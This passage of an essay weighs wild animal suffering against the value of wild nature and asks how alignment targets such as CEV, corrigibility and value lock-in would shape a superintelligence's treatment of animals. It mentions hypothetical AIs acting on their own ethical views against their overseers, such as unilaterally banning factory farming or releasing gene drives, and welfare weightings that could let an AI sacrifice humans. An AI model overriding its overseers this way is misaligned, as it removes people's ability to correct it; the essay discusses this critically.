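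For the foreseeable future, Katz rules out eradicating most predators or releasing ordinary gene drives across whole ecosystems. He is more hopeful about vaccinating deer against chronic wasting disease, which lasts 15 to 34 months. He would also consider eradicating the warble fly. Its larvae burrow through the flesh of deer and cattle, and the fly seems to matter little to other species. Riskier experiments could begin on islands or in fenced reserves, where mistakes would be less likely to spread. He admits that nobody has the data to put real numbers into the formula.

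A superintelligence should be able to lower *λ* by predicting better, and if it learned to restore extinct species, fewer losses would be permanent. But if such an AI may arrive within a few decades, irreversible steps are harder to justify today, because they might destroy parts of nature it could use. Animals would go on suffering during the wait, which is why the 2026 article rejects a policy of research alone.

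### The value of wild nature

As Sebo (2021) observes, animal ethicists have mostly written about pets and farm animals, and environmental ethicists about species and ecosystems. Neither group paid much attention to individual wild animals. Both now do, but they reach different conclusions.

Holmes Rolston argues in *Disvalues in nature* (1992) that predation, suffering and death belong to a larger system that also contains and produces value. Anyone who finds real badness in nature must, in his view, be prepared to find real goodness there too. According to the philosopher Ned Hettinger's summary in *Rolston, Chap. 4, CNV*, Rolston concludes that people should act on compassion towards animals in human care but not towards wild ones, which have no right to rescue from natural dangers. He also holds that some interventions damage a wild animal's own integrity as well as nature's.

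Hettinger grants that the suffering in predation is bad, but he argues in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation* (2010) that predation also has a "tragic beauty" that people can rightly appreciate.

The problem with both arguments is that an animal in pain doesn't benefit from the system's value or the scene's beauty. People wouldn't let a famine continue because it was part of a magnificent history. Rolston would answer that famine victims belong to human culture and elk do not, but that difference doesn't make the elk's pain any milder.

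Some philosophers take positions in between. Raterman argues that a person can lament predation without having to prevent it. In *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, Jennifer Everett argues that people who care about animals' welfare need not protect the rabbit from the fox, and that their principles do not belittle nature.

Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, explain that managing land for animals' welfare generally conflicts with conservationists' goal of protecting natural processes, because those processes include hunger, predation and competition. Park managers would have to ask whether a reserve helps its animals or just preserves the conditions in which they suffer. They would also have to reconsider captive breeding, the return of lost species, and the idea of an invasive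 species. Sandler and Palmer doubt that an ecosystem designed for welfare would still function as an ecosystem, and think it would resemble a large zoo that keeps species from interacting.

The usual reply is that people already reshape nature for their own ends. Katz cites estimates that only 23% of land ecosystems and 13% of marine ones remain mostly free from human disturbance. Conservationists intervene too. New Zealanders kill large numbers of possums and stoats to protect native wildlife, sometimes by methods that cause great suffering. If it is acceptable to poison stoats to protect a species, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to vaccinate deer for their own benefit.

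This defeats the claim that people must never interfere, but not the position of a conservationist who interferes to keep ecosystems wild, and who may value the remaining wilderness more because so little is left. But even committed environmentalists sometimes put suffering first. Arne Naess, who founded the deep ecology movement, considered a parasite whose larvae live in the nostrils of reindeer and occasionally suffocate them. He accepted a presumption against wiping it out, but decided that the reindeer's "very prolonged, cruel sufferings" counted for more.

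A superintelligence could make such choices easier by removing a parasite and changing little else. But it could also plan every birth and death in a forest, which would then no longer be wild, even if it looked the same. Someone who shares Rolston's values would see this as a loss, and a greater one the better the AI managed the forest.

### The animals' independence

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reach a similar conclusion from political theory. In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, they treat wild animals as members of sovereign communities. On this view, as Sandler and Palmer explain, people have no political justification for entering and reorganising those communities, even to improve welfare, because this would undermine the animals' autonomy. Most people would object in the same way if a rich country took over a poor one because it could run the hospitals better.

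Clare Palmer's 2010 book *Animal Ethics in Context* bases the case against intervening on people's relationships with animals. It argues that people have special duties to animals they have made dependent or vulnerable, such as a dog bred to live in a house. They must not harm a fox in the woods, but they have no duty to feed it.

Palmer's view fits how people treat pets, but it is less convincing in an emergency. Most people think a hiker should help an injured stranger. If the hiker instead finds a tortoise stuck on its back, the animal is also in serious trouble and she can easily help. The lack of any earlier relationship doesn't excuse her from helping the stranger, so Palmer needs a special reason to think it excuses her from helping the tortoise.

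Critics of *Zoopolis* such as Bernd Ladwig start from animals' interests. Sovereignty is valuable to people largely because it protects things that matter to them, including a say in how they live. A fish larva has an interest in not starving, but it has no say in how its population lives and no obvious interest in that population's independence. Donaldson and Kymlicka can reply that intact ecosystems let animals flourish and that outsiders would probably disrupt this. But if a human state lost nearly all its citizens in infancy, few people would cite its sovereignty as a reason to keep vaccines out.

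The interest-based reply is weaker for wolves or elephants, which live for years, learn, and make choices. They may have an interest in directing their own lives that better food and medicine would not satisfy. Some critics see intervention as paternalistic, and even colonial, because a small group of mostly affluent and highly educated people claims to know what others want.

An AI that observed what animals chose under many conditions could rely less on guesswork, which would answer part of that charge. The rest would stand, because the AI would still be ruling the animals, however well it knew their wishes. Palmer's argument might lose much of its force, because people who built an AI that reorganised land and climate across the planet would make nearly every wild animal vulnerable to their decisions. By Palmer's standard, they might then owe those animals help.

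### The fear that research will recommend removal

Much of the interest in wild animal suffering comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some people in the movement worry that researchers will study wild animals for decades, conclude that most would be better off dead, and recommend eliminating them. People with this worry may say that eliminating the animals would be wrong however convincing the research was.

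Sandler and Palmer describe the same fear as a reduction to absurdity. If most wild animals' lives are bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare overrides every other value, then the collapse of wild vertebrate populations over the past 50 years looks like good news.

Abraham Rowe, who co-founded Wild Animal Initiative, replied that he knew of nobody in the field who thought animals would be better off dead. He distinguishes that view from support for reducing fertility so that fewer young are born only to die almost at once. People already use fertility control on horses, cats and mosquitoes without much public outrage. Others who have worked in the field say that most of their colleagues want wild animals to live good lives.

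Rowe's reply is reassuring about the researchers, but it doesn't settle what they might find, and Tomasik already leans towards having fewer animals. Anyone who would reject that conclusion whatever the evidence should also explain why. Many people think it would be better if fewer chickens lived in factory farms, because those lives are so bad. If some wild lives are as bad, defending those animals' existence requires a reason other than their own welfare.

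### Respect for what one has not made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On green*, tries to say what that value could be. The title comes from a colour scheme in the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which green stands for nature, tradition and restraint. Much of green's advice amounts to a warning that people know too little to remake the world safely, but Carlsmith thinks that treating green only as this warning leaves something out.

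His example is an ancient redwood that someone casually cuts down for lumber. He finds this repugnant, although he does not think of the tree as conscious. The usual reasons against cutting it down, such as the medicines a forest might yield, do not explain why this bothers him. He also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought people have some reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. On that view, an AI that replaced the Serengeti with a happier ecosystem would destroy something worth keeping, even if the new ecosystem was better overall.

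Carlsmith also thinks love and wonder depend on encountering things one doesn't control, and there would be fewer of those in a world that people could design completely. He grants that the need for restraint might shrink somewhat as AI brings more knowledge and power, but he suspects that people with that much power would need it even more.

Carlsmith presents the opposing case fairly. In a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, wizards defend the balance of nature, and their enemy tells them they invoke it only when they don't want to bother helping anyone. Carlsmith worries that respect for nature does often serve as an excuse for passivity. He notices that his own feelings favour big, old and impressive things. He also doubts that nature can guide anyone, since whatever people do is part of nature. His best guess is that much of the value of a good future lies in radical change.

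This objection is distinct from the fear that intervention would fail. If an AI could guarantee less suffering with no side effects, that would completely answer Delon and Purves's main argument, but not Carlsmith's unease about the redwood or Rolston's defence of wildness.

But this unease is a reason for regret and care, and does not by itself justify leaving animals in agony. People can mourn the end of a traditional way of life and still be glad that its children no longer die of measles. The loss is much harder to accept when the remedy is to remove the animals altogether, because none remain to enjoy a better life.

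## What the dispute means for the values given to an advanced AI

Whether a superintelligence would intervene in nature depends mostly on its alignment target, which is the set of values, wishes or instructions its builders intend it to follow. The target could be what people would want after long reflection, whatever the people in charge currently want, or a fixed set of present-day values. Hardly anyone proposed these targets with wild animals in mind, but a superintelligence would probably treat wild animals differently under each one.

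### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the most ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humans would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown closer together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew where the diamond was. An AI following CEV would work out what all of humanity would want in this way and act where the answers agree. A hiker who wants forests left alone because she pictures contented deer might want something else if she knew what warble fly larvae do to them.

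Some evidence suggests that reflection makes people care more about animals. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 45% of philosophers called eating animals wrong, as did 57% of those in applied ethics, against about 13% of the general public. But people who already care about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, and someone can object to slaughterhouses without wanting to stop foxes from hunting. Still, for CEV to favour helping wild animals, people would only have to think it a good thing to do, not a duty.

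In *CEV*, Tomasik doubts that anyone will build an AI based on CEV. He thinks power politics and economics will determine what advanced AI is for, and he can't imagine the American military adopting CEV. A company's AI would reflect the values of the few people who control the project. He sees this as another reason to spread concern for wild animals rather than promote CEV, which has a much broader appeal and for which his support is less needed.

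Tomasik also expects CEV to produce values he dislikes. Some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, and others want nature free from human interference. Learning more might change some of their minds, but he points out that people have thought carefully about abortion and still disagree. He suggests that humanity's extrapolated wishes could lead to more suffering than an AI that took over to pursue a pointless goal, such as making paperclips. By 2014 he had grown more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise among people with different values, though he still worried about its conclusions.

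Lasting disagreement would mostly make an AI following CEV hold back. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a strong, settled preference among 10% of people can cancel a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI also needs more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one, and should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Turning lions into herbivores is a very specific outcome, and many conservationists would presumably still object after reflection, so CEV would probably leave lions alone. Eradicating the warble fly would meet less resistance. Seeding other planets with wildlife would also need broad agreement, and a determined minority could block it. For people who prioritize preventing suffering, CEV therefore looks more useful for stopping new wild animal suffering than for ending existing suffering.

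### Whether animals should have a say

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues against consulting only humans about an AI's values. Moret compares CEV with a version that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose company builds the AI. Men might, on reflection, care equally about everyone, but few women would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Moret argues that animals run a greater risk under CEV because people feel less for creatures so unlike themselves and already cause them immense suffering for small benefits.

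Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would model each mind in detail, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning without changing the animal itself, and find out what the improved version wanted. New beings would get a say only once they existed, because otherwise the AI could create enormous numbers of easily pleased minds and serve only them. If people seeded a planet with wildlife, any animals that suffered there would have a say, and they would want the suffering to stop. Moret gives a similar answer to the worry that predators' wishes would make the AI violent. The victims' wishes would count too, and the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest there is.

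Moret admits that nobody knows what a better-informed squirrel would want. If the AI taught a springtail ecology and ethics, very little of the springtail would remain, so what it then wanted might depend mostly on how the AI chose to improve it. Moret also warns that an AI meant to serve every mind could create misery on a vast scale if it failed to recognise suffering in some of them. Trying to impose this target on people who preferred CEV could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Moret concludes that the target would be better than CEV if people could get it right, but leaves open whether anyone should try.

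Some defenders of the human-only version reply that it includes humans because they control what kind of AI gets built and must cooperate to avoid a race for control of the world, not because it ranks them above animals. Nobody has to bargain with animals, and anyone who cares about them can use some of their own influence on the animals' behalf, which the AI will take into account. If animals were added, these defenders argue, other people would want to add trees, dead ancestors or God, and the agreement would break down.

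This is a good reason to expect that a human-only list would be easier to agree on, but the argument doesn't fit Yudkowsky's own list well. As Moret points out, he would include children and people who have never heard of AI, and they have hardly more bargaining power than the cod. The arrangement would also protect animals unevenly. A few committed people could get animals helped by giving up little in return where most people don't care either way, as with the warble fly, but they would have to outbid anyone who wants a wilderness to stay as it is.

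### When ants outweigh people

If animals count directly, the AI's values must specify how much each one counts. There are about 20 quadrillion ants and 8 billion humans, so if each counts equally, ants outweigh people by 2.5 million to one. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, opposes building a strong utilitarian commitment to animals into an AI because he fears the AI might treat human extinction as minor collateral damage while improving the sea for tiny crustaceans called copepods.

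Giving cleverer animals more weight doesn't stop ants from outweighing people in total unless the difference in weight is huge. One option is to weight each animal by the logarithm of its number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, because the abilities of artificial neural networks grow roughly with the logarithm of their size. Humans have around 10¹⁴ synapses and ants around 10⁸, which gives a person a weight of 14 and an ant a weight of 8. The combined weight of all ants is still about 1.4 million times that of all people.

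An AI that tries to maximise total weighted welfare, and can choose how many of each animal exist, will favour the species with the highest weight per unit of food, land and energy. An ant needs about a ten-millionth of what a person needs. Unless a person counts for at least as much as 10 million ants, the AI gets a higher total by replacing people with ants, and then perhaps ants with something smaller. For this reason, some people claim that only weights proportional to an animal's resource needs are workable. The table tests that claim, assuming that people and ants can be equally well off by their own standards.

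| Weight proportional to | Ants equal to one person | All ants against all people | Which the AI would rather create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 1 | 2.5 million to 1 | Ants |
| Logarithm of synapses | 1.75 | 1.4 million to 1 | Ants |
| Synapses | 1 million | 2.5 to 1 | Ants |
| Resource needs | 10 million | 1 to 4 | Neither |
| Synapses squared | 1 trillion | 1 to 400,000 | People |

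The claim is correct for an AI of this kind, since any other weights would make it favour one species over another. It is too strong if the aim is only to protect people from ants, because the weights in the last row also do that, although they make ants nearly worthless.

It also depends on letting the AI replace one kind of animal with another. If the AI had to look after the animals that already exist, meeting every ant's needs would take only as many resources as meeting the needs of 2 billion people. Equal weights would still put ants first in a shortage, but if there were enough for all, no species would have to die out. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because an AI that ended hunger, disease and predation would cause a population explosion. It would then have to control births, and so would still be choosing which animals exist.

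Other fixes have problems too. If each species has a fixed total weight, divided among its members, a hundred people count for as much as ten billion, which gives the AI a reason to keep populations small. A cut-off at a billion synapses would exclude nearly all insects and include every mammal and bird, but it is hard to find a principled reason for that threshold.

Even people who press this objection concede that a superintelligence might one day succeed. With advanced nanotechnology (here, cheap machines small enough to tend insects) and great skill in genetic engineering, it could feed predators something other than prey and limit births in each species. They don't expect it to get this right the first time, and would want to be able to correct it.

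### Correctable or fixed

An AI is corrigible if it lets the people in charge correct it, change its goals or switch it off. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Dickens (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence must either be corrigible or have its values locked in. He hopes there is a third possibility but doesn't see how there could be.

A corrigible AI would do to nature whatever the people in charge told it to. At first, that would probably mean conservation, pest control and some vaccination. If the AI then discovered how much wild animals suffer, those people might or might not ask it to intervene more. Both sides of the dispute would benefit from being able to change a wrong policy, as long as the AI hadn't already done something irreversible. But the animals' welfare would depend on who was in charge, and a ruler who loved hunting, for example,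 could have the AI fill the forests with prey.

Value lock-in, in which one set of values permanently governs the future, would prevent people from correcting those values as they learn more. Eckerström Liedholm reports that surveys find some concern for wild animals and some support for narrow measures to help them, but little concern for rats or flies. An AI fixed on those values would probably protect species that people find attractive and occasionally rescue a whale, but let fish larvae starve indefinitely. People who love wilderness also have reason to fear lock-in, because an AI given McMahan's values instead might phase out predators, and nobody could then change its values.

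Some animal advocates may still want an AI that acts for the good of animals whatever its owners think. Dickens considers one that would ban factory farming, and warns that an AI that acts forcefully on its own ethical views could cause a catastrophe if its goal were even slightly wrong. The danger is greater with wild animals, because people know much less about a cod's life than about a caged hen's.

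### What AI companies have written down

AI companies currently shape their models partly through written documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. According to Dickens, it includes the welfare of animals, and of sentient beings generally, among the many things Claude should take into account. He can't tell what this would lead to in practice, but guesses that an AI built this way would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it works for.

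Anthropic's priorities support that guess. For the current phase of AI development, the company puts not undermining human oversight first, ahead of acting on good values. A far more capable Claude that kept these priorities might point out that parasites make wild deer suffer and suggest a remedy, but it should not release a gene drive on its own initiative.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is not a goal for models to pursue autonomously. An AI that followed the Spec closely would help wild animals mainly when people wanted it to.

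Ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI rarely mention animals. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 of them, completed before Anthropic's current constitution, which found that only two explicitly mentioned animal welfare. He prefers open-ended references to animals over strict rules, such as one against ever helping to plan a meal with meat, because a model might follow a strict rule even where it leads to a bad result.

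Researchers have also begun to test how much concern models show for animals. Eckerström Liedholm mentions AnimalHarmBench and CompassionBench, and cites earlier evidence that AI systems inherit people's biases against certain species. Jasmine Brazilek's *Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight* (March 2026), listed among the posts for EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), presents a newer test of AI agents that arrange travel. But people cause the harm in bullfights, and a model that refused to book one might still not help a wild buffalo dying of thirst. Its attitude toward suffering that people don't cause would matter most if AI came to manage ecosystems.

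### Would an AI that is good for people be good for animals?

In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion board for effective altruists, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AGI & Animals*, the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2026), deliberately let participants decide what "goes well" means.

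Eckerström Liedholm put the chance at about 30%. He thinks that if AI goes well for people, it will most likely be because it has roughly the values of an average person today, and he considers lock-in plausible. His standard for people is only that they be as well off as they are today, but he requires that animals' good experiences outweigh their bad ones, and by a meaningfully better ratio than now.

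Dickens arrived at 70%. He sees a 30% chance that people will have time to solve alignment thoroughly, either because AI arrives late or because they agree to wait. He thinks an AI built on such a solution, with a target like CEV, would have an 80% chance of being good for animals. He also sees a 15% chance that today's methods, or extensions of them, will turn out to work, and in that case he gives animals even odds. His sum is

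(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ 45% = 70%.

Dividing by 45% leaves out the futures in which AI kills everyone or his whole picture is mistaken.

Most of Dickens's optimism comes from the thorough solution, which accounts for two thirds of the futures he counts. If only today's methods worked, his answer would be 50%. Someone could reach Eckerström Liedholm's 30% by keeping Dickens's 80% chance that a thorough solution would be good for animals, but expecting such a solution in only a sixth of the good futures and giving today's methods a 20% chance of being good for animals. Nobody has data for any of these figures, and Dickens chose 50% for today's methods because he had no idea whether they would be good or bad for animals.

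The two estimates also cover different animals. Eckerström Liedholm concentrates on wild animals, while Dickens includes all animals. Dickens expects a superintelligence to invent cheap synthetic meat, which could greatly help farmed animals without helping wild ones. Dickens thinks it is harder to weigh people's wish for nature to exist against the suffering of the animals in it.

Jim Buhler, who voted 0%, thinks people should believe neither that AI will go well for animals nor that it will go badly. He thinks so many considerations point each way that weighing them is unlikely to give a better answer than chance. *Best of*, the Forum's selection from the week's posts, compares this to the sceptics' skill of balancing arguments until the reader can't lean either way.

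Buhler also disagrees with others about what to compare a good outcome with. If the alternative to a safe AI is one that kills or disempowers people, farming would probably end then too, so he thinks its end can't be counted as a benefit of AI safety. Katz compares a good outcome mainly with a world in which people gradually come to care about wild animals. Lock-in would stop that progress, which is partly why he put the chance that AI would be good for animals at only 20%.

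The vote leaned slightly towards disagreement. One participant, Steven Rouk, noticed clusters around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree". But voters interpreted the question so differently that their positions are hard to compare. The poll defined "probably" as a 70% chance, which was exactly Dickens's estimate, so he wondered whether he should vote in the middle.

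People with similar estimates could still disagree about what to do. Aidan Kankyoku also put the chance at 70%, but thought the remaining risk justified work on aligning AI with animals' interests in particular. Eckerström Liedholm wants such work too, although he was far more pessimistic. But he warns advocates not to push for an ideal AI, because he suspects it would be much harder to build safely than an obedient one, so campaigning for it could do more harm than good.
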